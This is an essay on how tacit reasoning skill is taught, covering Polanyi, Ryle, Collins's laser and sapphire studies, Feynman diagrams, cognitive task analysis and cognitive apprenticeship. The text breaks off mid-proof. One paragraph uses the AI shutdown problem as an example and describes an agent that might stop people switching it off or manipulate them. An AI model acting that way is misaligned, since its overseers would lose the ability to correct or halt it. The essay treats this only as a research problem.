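# Cognitive apprenticeship and tutorials as ways to teach tacit reasoning skill

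## What is tacit reasoning skill, and who tries to teach it?

Tacit reasoning skill is the part of thinking well in a field that people use but haven't fully put into words, or can't. It includes choosing a question worth asking, sensing which step of an argument is weak, and knowing when to give up on an approach. Universities have mostly left learners to pick it up through close contact with experts in tutorials, seminars and research supervision. Education researchers have tried to turn that contact into a deliberate method called cognitive apprenticeship. Some programmes that train people for theoretical AI safety research now rely on the same kind of contact.

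Suppose two students, Ruth and Tom, have read the moral philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief. Singer says that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He rests his case on the general principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Ruth and Tom can both recite the premises and the usual objections. When their tutor asks for a criticism, Tom doubts whether aid works, then wonders whether distance matters, then whether the rich have earned their money. Ruth points out that the pond case supports a duty to make one small sacrifice, while the principle requires sacrifice after sacrifice, until the next would mean giving up something comparable to what it prevents. A person could accept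 the duty to rescue the child and still reject the principle. Singer has replies, and Ruth may turn out to be wrong. But although Tom knows everything she knows, only Ruth has found the step that the argument relies on most and supports least.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most of his examples are bodily or perceptual. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, even if she holds a false theory about it. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, though any description they could give of it would fit millions of others.

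Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained such cases by separating what we attend to from what we rely on while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat; if he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke. In Polanyi's account, knowledge is tacit to the extent that people cannot identify the particulars they rely on. He thought that breaking a skill into its elements can still help a learner, provided the learner then puts them back together. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student has to learn to apply the list at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance.

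Polanyi argued that a teacher can teach a skill without being able to say everything it consists of. In his account, instructions always leave a gap that the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say.

Polanyi had made a stronger claim in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules that even the master does not know, and must imitate uncritically to get them. *Tacit Knowledge*, a paper from the London School of Economics, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of his view. The weak reading is that the rules of a skill work without being stated, and may work better that way, while the strong reading is that nobody could state them. Polanyi's examples support the weak reading well but the strong one poorly, since a cyclist's inability to explain how she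 balances does not show that an observer with good instruments could not explain it. Uncritical imitation is also an odd way to learn reasoning, because a student who copies a philosopher's verdicts without questioning them misses most of what the philosopher does.

### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made a related point about thinking in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that no amount of the first adds up to the second. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. Tom is in much the same situation with his list of objections.

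Ryle's target was the view that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some rule and then follows it. His argument against it goes like this:

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consult a rule for doing it.
2. Consulting a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. Tom might remember the maxim "attack the premise that carries the most weight" and then pick the wrong premise, or he might remember a maxim that has no bearing on the case.
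3. So the consulting has to be intelligent too, if it is to make the action intelligent.
4. By step 1, Tom must then first consult a further rule, about which rules to use and how to apply them.
5. Consulting that rule well requires another, and so on without end, so that nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle compared the supposition to a world where nobody has money and everyone hopes to start with a loan.

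A second version concerns a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and still cannot see that the conclusion follows. Adding more statements of the same kind never helps, because the pupil lacks the ability to infer one truth from others. Ryle took this puzzle from Lewis Carroll.

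Ryle thought that people who already reason well can extract rules from what they do, and that these rules then serve beginners as "banisters for toddlers". But learning a method, unlike learning a fact, takes exercises, with criticism and examples. Ryle distinguished this training from drill, which is how a circus seal learns a trick. A recruit who is trained to read a map learns to judge his own performance and can then correct himself. Ryle counted philosophy and mathematics among the skills learned this way. His account seems a better picture of learning to reason than Polanyi's uncritical apprentice.

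Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for decades, but Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the dispute around two premises that the regress needs. The first, that people use knowledge of how to do something whenever they do it, holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, while a clumsy person who trips does not. The second, that people contemplate a fact whenever they use their knowledge of it, looks false as it stands. People who know that turning the knob opens the door use that knowledge every time they leave the room, usually without thinking about it. If some contemplation happens even then, it is automatic and requires no know-how, so the regress stops in either case.

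Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim. But a beginner could learn this from an instructor who points at a swimmer and truly says, "That is a way you could swim too," and still not know how to swim. Defenders of the account reply that the beginner knows the right fact but does not grasp it in the practical way that know-how requires. Critics find this practical way of grasping a fact obscure, or suspect that it is know-how under another name. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, held that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously.

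The reply does seem to defeat this form of the regress, but one that the philosopher Brian Weatherson put forward in 2017 is harder to dismiss. Thinking of the right consideration can be intelligent even when nobody decides to do it, as when the gap in Singer's argument simply strikes Ruth. If that too needs know-how, and know-how is knowledge of facts, the regress starts again. One possible answer, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that such thinking may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

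People can teach a skill without settling most of this debate. Both sides accept that hearing a true sentence about swimming does not teach someone to swim. Those who side with Stanley and Williamson can say that the practical grasp of a fact takes time and practice and cannot be passed on by telling, so lectures may not be enough even if they are right. Experts may be able to explain their skill even if Ryle is right, since he thought it always possible in principle to say why a skilled person tends to succeed, and people do learn some tasks from manuals. Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, starts from the point that we learn a great deal from other people without simply accepting what they say as true. In a tutorial, a student may learn from having to answer the tutor's objection even if the objection is mistaken. How much of an expert's skill can be put into words has to be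 found out by observation, and the sociologist Harry Collins studied this in laboratories.

### What a teacher could aim at

Reasoning well is too broad a skill to teach in one lesson, but it divides roughly into smaller skills. One is spotting weak steps in an argument, as Ruth did. A teacher can give students practice by handing out arguments and asking where each is most likely to fail. Another skill, needed earlier, is choosing which questions to work on. A graduate student faces hundreds of open questions, but few would change anyone's mind if answered, and the student has the means to answer even fewer. A supervisor might ask the student to rank five possible questions and defend the ranking.

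Tacit reasoning skill also includes control strategies, the decisions that steer problem solving, such as which approach to try and when to drop it. After deciding to question whether aid works, Tom could spend a week on the statistics before noticing that Singer can concede most of them and restate his argument for the charities that do work. Decisions like these rarely show in a finished essay, so a teacher who wants to correct them has to see the work in progress.

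A reasoner also needs standards for when an argument is good enough. Ruth's objection is not ready until she has tested it against the natural reply that people would still have to give up a lot under a weaker principle, one that required them to sacrifice only what has no moral significance. A student whose standards are too low will stop before considering that reply, though impossibly high standards would keep her from ever handing anything in.

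Researchers often use "research taste" to mean judgement about which questions, assumptions and next steps are worth pursuing. It spans the whole list, which is divided only for convenience. Practice in finding flaws might not improve a student's choice of questions, and could even make it worse if the student learns to see what is wrong with every project.

Several forms of teaching are meant to develop these abilities. In cognitive apprenticeship, an expert teaches a mental skill much as a carpenter teaches carpentry. The expert and learner make their thinking visible to each other through six methods that range from demonstration to independent exploration. In an Oxford-style tutorial, a tutor regularly meets with one or a few students to discuss work they have prepared. In seminar critique, one person presents an argument and must answer a group's objections. In research supervision,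 an experienced researcher guides a newcomer's own project, often for years.

Conceptual alignment research depends heavily on the same abilities. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, and its conceptual part relies mainly on argument, definition and theory, with little experiment. One example is the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI agent that pursues its goals well but neither stops people from switching it off nor manipulates them into doing so. Making the agent value being switched off and staying on equally would remove its reason to disable the off switch, but would also leave it with no reason to keep the switch working. Noticing that flaw takes the same kind of skill that Ruth showed with the pond. The programmes that train newcomers for this work rely mainly on mentors.

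### How to tell whether the teaching works

Suppose a department teaches reasoning to one group by lectures and to another by tutorials, then gives both the same exam. The lecture group averages 60 marks out of 100 and the tutorial group averages 64. Whether four marks is a large difference depends on how much marks vary within each group. The standard deviation measures this variation, and is roughly the typical distance between a student's mark and the group's average. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 marks in both groups, the effect size is (64 − 60) / 10 = 0.4. If it is 20 marks, the effect size is 0.2.

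Researchers write the effect size as d, or as g when they have corrected it for small samples. With ten students in each group, a d of 0.40 becomes a g of about 0.38. If marks follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 puts the average tutorial student above about 66 per cent of the lecture group. The groups still overlap a good deal, and if you picked one student at random from each, the lecture student would do better about 39 per cent of the time. The effect size also depends on what the exam tests, since Ruth and Tom would get the same mark on one that asks students to list the standard objections to Singer.

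An effect size measures a gap but does not show its cause. If the department gave its tutorial places to the students who did best at interview, those students might have averaged 64 after lectures too. The effect size would still be 0.4, even though the tutorials added nothing. This is a selection effect, a difference in results caused by who entered a programme rather than by what it taught. It can distort any comparison between graduates of a selective programme and everyone else. Researchers can adjust for earlier grades, but hardly for curiosity or persistence that nobody recorded.

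Random assignment deals with this by tossing a coin for each student who qualifies, so that before the teaching starts the groups differ only by chance, even in traits nobody recorded. Selection can return if weaker students then drop out of one group. Chance differences can also be large in small trials. If the methods work equally well, a gap of at least 0.4 standard deviations in either direction appears in over a third of trials with ten students in each group, but in fewer than one in ten thousand with 200 in each. A research mentor usually takes on a handful of people at a time, so even a programme willing to assign students at random would have to pool the results of many mentors to learn much from them.

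## How much of an expert's skill can be written down?

Harry Collins studied this question among physicists who were trying to copy one another's TEA lasers, a type of gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all of them about where their know-how had come from. He found the laboratories by asking each one to name others. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others.

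A copied laser is a good test of what people have learned because it either works or it doesn't. Harry Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), an interview about his career, that the beam of a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. When a student finds a good objection to Singer, there is no equally clear sign of success.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from others with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser.

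The unsuccessful builders often lacked quite ordinary knowledge. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. But the long lead had too much inductance, so it opposed the sudden surge of current that the laser needed. People who had visited a working laser had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too. Another laboratory believed its electrodes had to match a set of equations very precisely, but could not machine them to that shape. Two other laboratories had built working lasers with cruder electrodes. One, also British, had shaped them roughly with templates and a file, and the other, in America, had used aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that a little cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

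None of this shows that the knowledge was impossible to write down. The instruction to keep the lead short, for example, could have been written in four words. Some of the physicists also withheld information on purpose, and one at the Canadian laboratory admitted that their articles never gave enough detail for a competitor to copy the work. Others could not have explained their lasers even if they had wanted to. One had four theories of how his worked that all contradicted one another. Visiting a laboratory often wasn't enough either, and the visitors had to come back or telephone.

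Collins thought the laser suited his argument particularly well, because the field was new and much of the skill lay in visible objects. He did not rule out that someone might one day build a laser from publications. An unusually detailed article later appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory set out to follow it, its members first phoned the article's authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

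### The sapphire that nobody else could measure

In the other case, which went on for much longer, physicists at Moscow State University had been reporting for about 20 years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, kept vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. The more slowly the vibration dies away, the higher the crystal's quality factor, or Q. The Moscow group reported Qs of up to 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors and tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million. Some Western physicists had begun to doubt the Russian figures.

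Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, described how the Glasgow group finally measured a high Q in sapphire. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay with a laser. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the crystal look worse than it is. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. After he left, the Glasgow physicists tried twenty ways of hanging a crystal he had left with them, but never measured a Q far above 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the notebooks and told them that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another one in the summer of 1999, and after another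 week of work they measured a Q of over 100 million.

By then the Glasgow group had changed many small things. Checkhov used a much shorter thread than theirs, which made it less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He used fine silk instead of their piano wire, and greased it with lard or by running it behind his ear. For trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the time spent pumping out air and let him make more attempts. He was also far more patient. The Glasgow physicists had tended to accept a figure once several runs had produced it, while Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

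The Glasgow physicists gained confidence as well as technique from their visits. A few days in Moscow convinced them that the Russian figures were right before they had seen a high reading themselves, and this kept them going through months of failure. It is hard to say how much of their success came from better methods and how much from persistence. Contact may not have been necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently matched the Moscow results using tungsten wire. Collins proposed that experimenters publish how many attempts a result had taken them and how many it still took, so readers would at least know how long to persist.

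### Five kinds of knowledge that contact passes on

Collins identified five kinds of knowledge from the sapphire work that people can pass on by working together. Better writing could convey some of them without a visit, and all five have rough equivalents in philosophy.

Concealed knowledge is what experts could explain but don't, either because they want to keep an advantage or because the journal has no room. Checkhov's use of a poorer vacuum for trial runs may be an example, since few people would think of publishing it. A longer and franker article could replace the visit for this kind of knowledge. Philosophers also conceal a good deal, usually without meaning to. A published paper gives the final argument but leaves out the versions that failed and any example the author dropped because it supported the wrong conclusion. A supervisor could pass most of this on by handing over the old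 drafts.

Mismatched salience means that the expert and the learner are paying attention to different things, so the expert does not know what to explain and the learner does not know what to ask. A diagram in the Moscow group's book showed a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a sketch not drawn to scale. An author can correct such a misunderstanding only after somebody has noticed it, and the easiest way to notice is to see a learner go wrong. If a tutor writes "look harder at the pond" on Tom's essay, Tom may start to wonder how often children really fall into ponds, when the tutor wanted him to compare the case with Singer's principle. The tutor will discover the misunderstanding as soon as Tom replies. This takes an exchange, but not necessarily in person, and letters might be enough.

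Some knowledge is ostensive, meaning that the expert has to show it or point to it. One Glasgow physicist could look at the band of grease on a crystal and tell that there was not quite enough, but he could not state the right amount. Collins thought that words, diagrams and photographs were not enough to convey this kind of knowledge. Philosophy students have a similar problem learning what counts as a strained reading of an opponent, or as a clear enough definition. But most of what a philosopher needs to point at is text, so a printed collection of good and bad paragraphs with notes in the margin could show them much of this.

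With unrecognised knowledge, neither the expert nor the learner realises that anything important has passed between them. The expert does something out of habit and the learner copies it, much as Stradivari's apprentices learned to use a varnish whose importance people recognised only centuries later. Nobody can write such knowledge down until someone works out that it matters, although an observer may work this out when the expert cannot. For example, a theorist might always try a new definition on the most trivial case first, without thinking of this as a method, and her students might come to do the same. They might just as easily pick up her habit of dismissing certain objections too quickly, since learners can't choose only the good habits if they don't know what they are copying.

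Uncognizable knowledge is the most controversial of the five. People form correct sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it, and they learn to do so by living among other speakers. Collins thought that parts of experimental practice are like this and that only apprenticeship can pass them on. In philosophy, the nearest equivalent may be a sense of which remarks count as reasons for a claim and which merely concern the same topic. No manual could supply that to someone who lacked it altogether, though wide reading might help. But Collins found that no knowledge of this kind seemed to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared a broad language of science. His best case is therefore good evidence that some knowledge is hard to write down, but it is little evidence either way on whether any is impossible to write down.

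### Does theory travel better on paper?

The historian David Kaiser examined whether theorists, whose work requires no laboratory technique, can learn new methods from articles. He traced how physicists took up Feynman diagrams, which Richard Feynman introduced in 1948 for calculations about electrons and light. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging particles of light called photons, and in principle they can exchange any number. To predict what will happen, a theorist has to add up a mathematical term for every way the exchange could go. Each extra photon makes a term more than a hundred times smaller, so the first few terms are usually enough, but even these are easy to muddle because there are nine ways to exchange just two photons. Feynman drew a small picture for each way, with straight lines for electrons and wavy ones for photons. Each part of the picture stood for a piece of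 the formula, so a theorist who drew all the pictures would not forget a term.

Feynman's first talk on his diagrams, to a meeting of 28 theorists, went badly, and several of them asked what the rules for drawing them were. Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had discussed the diagrams with Feynman for months, soon published two articles that derived them from first principles and explained step by step how to draw them and turn them into formulas. The articles gave proper instructions to any theorist with access to a library.

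Few physicists seem to have learned to use Feynman diagrams from written instructions alone. Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, counted 114 authors who used the diagrams between 1949 and 1954 in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The great majority had learned from Dyson at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, or from someone he had taught there, and all but two of the rest had dealt directly with Feynman. The young researchers Dyson taught soon took jobs elsewhere, and they and the students and colleagues they trained there wrote more than four-fifths of the articles. Smeenk, in *Tools without Theories*, a review of Kaiser's book on the subject, sums up the finding as "almost no pedagogy at a distance". Nobody from Dyson's network worked at the University of Pennsylvania, for example, and one of his first converts had to advise a graduate student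 there to choose another topic or drop out.

Senior theorists needed conversation too. In 1947 Enrico Fermi could not follow a paper by Hans Bethe well enough to extend its calculation until the two met and talked it through, although both were experts in the field and had worked closely together during the war.

Kaiser's count covers only physicists who used the diagrams in print, and others might have understood Dyson's articles but had different problems to work on. Selection probably also played a part, since the Institute took in promising young theorists who might have adopted a new method anyway. And a mentor who teaches a technique usually suggests something to do with it. Even so, if reading the articles were enough, it would be odd for whole departments to lack anyone with the talent or interest to learn from them.

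A small group of theorists in the Soviet Union learned the diagrams from publications, with no personal contact that historians have found. They became competent at one way of calculating with the diagrams but did not pick up a sense of what else they might be good for, while physicists who were in touch with other users kept inventing new uses. Publications conveyed the rules well, and by the early 2000s the rules were so explicit that a physicist could download a program that drew and evaluated a thousand simple diagrams in about five minutes.

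Mathematicians at Cambridge relied on personal teaching in the nineteenth century, as the historian Andrew Warwick described in a 2003 book. Students sat the Mathematical Tripos, an examination that ranked them by their marks, and most paid a private coach to prepare them. The coaches set them harder and harder problems to solve as fast as possible. Edward Routh, the most successful coach, worked from morning to night during term for about thirty years.

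James Clerk Maxwell wrote his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) mainly for Cambridge undergraduates, according to *The Cantabrigian tales* (Farmelo, 2003), a review of Warwick's book *Masters of Theory*. Yet it baffled most of Maxwell's colleagues at first. Cambridge mathematicians took ten years to understand it and work it into their teaching and examinations, according to Garber's (2004) review of the book, also titled *Masters of Theory*. Written explanation clearly has limits if a textbook by the leading expert could baffle readers this well trained.

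Little of what the Tripos coaches did was mysterious. They worked largely on paper, choosing problems and drilling students in how to solve them. Their success is better evidence that students need practice than that part of mathematical skill can't be put into words. Coaching also didn't reliably produce research taste. SIAM News' *The Tripos in a Century of Mathematical Physics at Cambridge University* (2004) reports that all the major Cambridge researchers had ranked high in the Tripos, but that many of the students who came top did little or no research afterwards. And because almost everyone hired a coach, nobody can compare coached students with similar students who had no coach.

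A student who learns judgement from a small circle of experts will probably overlook the same things they do. This happened at Cambridge, where the mathematics of general relativity was not in the Tripos and theorists took a long time to appreciate Einstein. Farmelo suspects that most scientists will conclude that they were slow to understand him, but Warwick defends them. They expected the properties of space and time to emerge from their own theories, and by the standards they had learned, Einstein had not shown that his approach was plausible.

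### Asking experts what they leave out

In all these cases, learners had to rely on what the experts happened to tell or show them. Cognitive task analysis is an attempt to get more from the experts. An interviewer asks an expert to describe a task, then goes back over every step and asks what the expert had to decide, what signs the decision depended on and what a beginner would get wrong. The interviewer usually does this with several experts, merges their accounts and asks another expert to check the result. Richard Clark, David Feldon and other education researchers who use the method think experts leave things out mainly because decisions become automatic with practice, so people stop noticing that they make them.

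Some of the clearest studies are of surgeons. In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan, Clark and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared what the surgeons said with a full list of steps they had compiled from structured interviews. On average, the surgeons left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. In the interviews, they described 44 per cent of all the steps unprompted and 66 per cent once the interviewer probed. Clark and colleagues had found something similar in 2012, when ten trauma surgeons described how to place a temporary tube in a damaged artery. Those who spoke without prompting left out nearly 70 per cent of the decisions, though only one of the ten gave a structured interview for comparison.

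These are small studies of two operations. A list made from interviews can't include anything that all the experts failed to mention, so experts could be omitting more than the figures suggest. But a step that a surgeon leaves out of a lesson may be one that any trainee would see on the film.

Learners seem to benefit when teachers put the missing steps back. In a 2013 meta-analysis of training based on cognitive task analysis, Tofel-Grehl and Feldon found an average effect size of g = 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who had such training scored higher than about 81 per cent of the comparison group. The effect varied a lot with the interview method and the setting. Careful preparation may also explain part of it, since a teacher who has spent weeks listing every decision in a task is likely to explain the task more clearly in other ways too.

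Most of this training concerned practical or technical tasks, but Feldon and colleagues tried the method on scientific reasoning in a 2010 study. They gave 314 undergraduates in a biology laboratory course extra instruction, using material drawn either from structured interviews with expert biologists or written by an award-winning biology teacher. Neither the students nor the people who marked their work knew which material each student had received. Students who had the interview-based material wrote better laboratory reports and were less likely to drop the course. Writing such reports is much closer to philosophy than surgery is, since the writer has to weigh other explanations and admit what the data cannot show. The award-winning teacher presumably knew how to do this, but had not put all of it into the lessons.

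An interviewer could question Ruth in the same way. If asked why she had stopped at the step from the pond to the principle, she might at first say only that it looked wrong. If the interviewer then asked what would have made it look right, she might say that the story would have to go on, with another child in another pond every day, and that she would have to feel as sure about the hundredth rescue as about the first. Tom could use that answer to test any argument that moves from one striking case to a general principle.

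### Merely unsaid, or impossible to say?

*A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial in *Nature*, called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot", or open to debate, but the rest of the editorial is less sceptical. It accepts that reliance on tacit knowledge delayed the sapphire measurements, and it mentions security analysts who think that nuclear weapons expertise is fading because nobody tests the weapons any more. Its main reason for doubt is that better communication is making more of this knowledge explicit, for example through a journal that has scientists film their techniques. But it offers no new evidence about how much a film can convey, and it slightly overstates the importance of the grease from Checkhov's skin, since lard worked as well in Collins's account.

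Most of the facts the physicists were missing could be put into words, but nobody had done so. Once someone noticed that the lead was too long or the thread should be shorter, they could pass it on in one sentence. The surgeons' figures support this, because follow-up questions recovered a good part of what each surgeon had left out, and other surgeons could supply much of the rest. Nobody has made a similar count for philosophers. It would probably be harder, since no operation has steps as open-ended as "find what is wrong with this argument".

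The parts of a skill that are hard to put into words seem to be mostly judgments of degree and fit, such as how much grease is enough, when to believe a run of identical readings, or what else a diagram might be good for. Experts can give rules for these too, but like Ryle's poor chess player, a person can know a rule and not see that it applies. A tutor could write Ruth's test on a card for Tom, but Tom might not see where to use it if, in the next argument he reads, the striking case comes three pages after the principle and doesn't look like a case.

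## How does cognitive apprenticeship make thinking visible?

Cognitive apprenticeship is meant to teach Tom when to use a rule like the one on his card. He watches an expert work on a real problem and say aloud what she is thinking. Then he tries similar problems while she watches and helps. Allan Collins (not the sociologist Harry Collins), John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed the model in 1989. Collins, Brown and Ann Holum restated it for schoolteachers in *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1991).

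Cognitive apprenticeship is based on the way tailors and cabinetmakers train apprentices, with three changes. First, the teacher and the student both have to think aloud, because neither can see the other's reasoning the way an apprentice tailor can watch the master's hands. Second, the teacher has to set tasks whose point the student can see. An apprentice tailor knows what a shirt is for, but a student may not know why anyone would spend an afternoon on one premise. Third, teachers are supposed to vary the tasks and ask students what the tasks have in common. A tailor can spend a whole career on garments, but a student who learns to criticise Singer should then be able to criticise other philosophers.

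Tailors' apprentices sew together pieces that someone else has cut before they learn to cut cloth themselves, so they understand the whole garment early. Collins, Brown and Holum recommend teaching mental skills in the same order. A tutor could give Ruth's objection to Tom, have him write it up and answer the obvious reply, and only later ask him to find an objection of his own.

The model is meant to teach four kinds of knowledge. Domain knowledge is the facts, concepts and procedures of a subject, such as what Singer's premises are. Heuristic strategies are rules of thumb that often work, like Ruth's trick of repeating the pond story every day. Control strategies are ways of choosing among these rules. Learning strategies are ways of acquiring the other three kinds, such as finding readers who can explain their criticisms as well as make them. Schools mostly teach domain knowledge. Collins,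 Brown and Holum think that experts usually know the strategies tacitly, but that strategies are useless to someone who doesn't know the subject. They recommend lectures and books for much factual learning, and wouldn't use cognitive apprenticeship to teach French conjugations or the periodic table.

### The six methods

In modelling, an expert does the real task in front of learners while thinking aloud. Ruth and Tom's tutor might open an article she has never read and say that one premise looks safe, that another needs an example, or that she has lost track of the argument and will go back a page. The students listen for what makes her stop. They probably learn more if they know they will have to do the same thing next, and more still if they have already tried and got stuck. The tutor may leave out decisions she makes automatically, as the surgeons did. She may also prepare so well that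 she no longer hesitates, and then the students may learn no more than they would from reading a published paper.

In coaching, the learner does the task while the expert watches and gives hints, feedback and new tasks. Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who taught a college course in problem solving, thought he could not coach students properly on their homework because they had made all their decisions before he saw it. Coaches can also speak too soon. If the tutor points to the step from the pond to the principle after ten seconds, Tom may write a decent objection without any practice in finding one.

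Scaffolding is temporary support that lets a learner do a task too hard to do alone, and fading is its gradual removal. Palincsar and Brown (1984), in *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Fostering and Comprehension-Monitoring Activities*, printed a transcript that shows both. The teacher wanted Charles, a boy of about twelve, to make up a question about each paragraph he read. On the first day he couldn't think of one about a paragraph on snakes, so she supplied "Why are the snakes called pit vipers?", and he garbled it twice before repeating a version of it. On the fourth day she waited until he had most of the pieces of a question and then put them together for him. On the seventh she gave him only the opening words, "What happens when". By the fifteenth day he could ask a good question about scientists at the South Pole without any help.

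She could do this because she knew each day what Charles could almost do. A teacher who misjudges this will either do the learner's thinking for him or give him too little help. Computers seem to do this poorly. *The Cognitive Apprenticeship Model in Educational Practice*, a research review by Dennen and Burner, describes five studies of a multimedia version in which scaffolding was the weakest part. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* gives an average effect of g = 0.53 for such support in science and mathematics. Oddly, the effect was larger in studies that never removed the support than in studies that removed it on a fixed schedule. The studies may have differed in other ways, but one possible reason is that a fixed schedule removes support whether or not the learner is ready.

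In articulation, the learner puts his own reasoning into words. The tutor might give Tom two objections to Singer and ask which is better and why, or have him act as critic for another student's essay. Once he has said what makes an objection good, he may be able to apply that standard to his own work. But the reasons he gives may not be the ones that led him to his judgment. He may also learn to say "this premise carries the most weight" because tutors approve of it.

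Reflection means comparing one's own way of working with that of an expert or another student. Tom could record himself thinking aloud about an argument and play it back beside a recording of Ruth. A full recording contains too much detail, so Collins, Brown and Holum suggest a replay that picks out the main decisions. Tom might still compare only the conclusions and notice that Ruth's was better without learning how she reached it.

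Of the six methods, exploration has the most to do with research taste. The teacher stops supplying problems and sets only a broad goal. The student picks a question within it, and may change the goal if something more interesting turns up. One suggestion for writing classes is to have students defend the most outrageous thesis they can think of. Students get practice in choosing questions only if the teacher steps back, but if she does so too early, they may choose dull or hopeless ones, because they don't automatically know how to explore a subject.

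### A problem about reversed polynomials

Schoenfeld used a problem in algebra to show students how a mathematician decides what to try. Take a polynomial such as 3x² + x + 8 and reverse its coefficients to get 8x² + x + 3. A root is a value of x that makes a polynomial equal to zero. The problem is to find out how the roots of any polynomial are related to the roots of its reversed version, and to prove it. In general form, the two polynomials are

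P(x) = aₙxⁿ + aₙ₋₁xⁿ⁻¹ + … + a₁x + a₀

Q(x) = a₀xⁿ + a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + … + aₙ₋₁x + aₙ

where neither aₙ nor a₀ is zero.

Schoenfeld starts by admitting that he has no general method for finding the roots of one polynomial, let alone for comparing the roots of two. So his first control decision is to leave the general problem alone and look at simple cases. He picks quadratics because he can solve them. The standard formula gives the roots of ax² + bx + c and cx² + bx + a as

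(−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a  and  (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2c.

The top halves are the same, which looks promising, but he can't see how to use that. His second control decision is to give this approach only a minute or two, after which he may have to try something else.

He looks at an even simpler case. The root of ax + b is −b/a and the root of bx + a is −a/b, so the two roots are reciprocals (each is 1 divided by the other). He has just found the answer to the whole problem, but he remarks that it isn't very interesting in itself and goes back to quadratics.

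His third control decision is to switch to examples with actual numbers, building the quadratics from factors so that he can read off the roots. He tries (x + 2)(x + 3), which is x² + 5x + 6 and has roots −2 and −3. The reversed polynomial is 6x² + 5x + 1, or (2x + 1)(3x + 1), with roots −1/2 and −1/3. The roots are reciprocals of the original ones again, and this time he is interested. He tests a less tidy example, (3x + 5)(2x − 7), or 6x² − 11x − 35, with roots −5/3 and 7/2. The reversed polynomial, −35x² − 11x + 6, has roots −3/5 and 2/7. He decides that this can't be an accident and notices that the numbers inside the factors have been reversed too. In letters, (ax + b)(cx + d) turns into (bx + a)(dx + c).

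He now has a conjecture, that the roots of Q are the reciprocals of the roots of P. The obvious next step is to extend the argument about factors to longer polynomials. But not every polynomial factors conveniently, and keeping track of the coefficients would be messy. His fourth control decision is to stop, restate the problem as a conjecture to prove, and start again from what the words mean. If r is a root of P, then P(r) = 0. He wants to show that 1/r is a root of Q, which means that Q(1/r) = 0. Before trying this in general, he checks it on a quadratic:

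Q(1/r) = c/r² + b/r + a = (c + br + ar²)/r² = P(r)/r² = 0.

It works, and he can see that the same step will work for any length. The proof is short. Let r be a root of P. It can't be zero, because P(0) = a₀, which isn't zero. Then

Q(1/r) = a₀/rⁿ + a₁/rⁿ⁻¹ + … + aₙ = (a₀ + a₁r + … + aₙrⁿ)/rⁿ = P(r)/rⁿ = 0,

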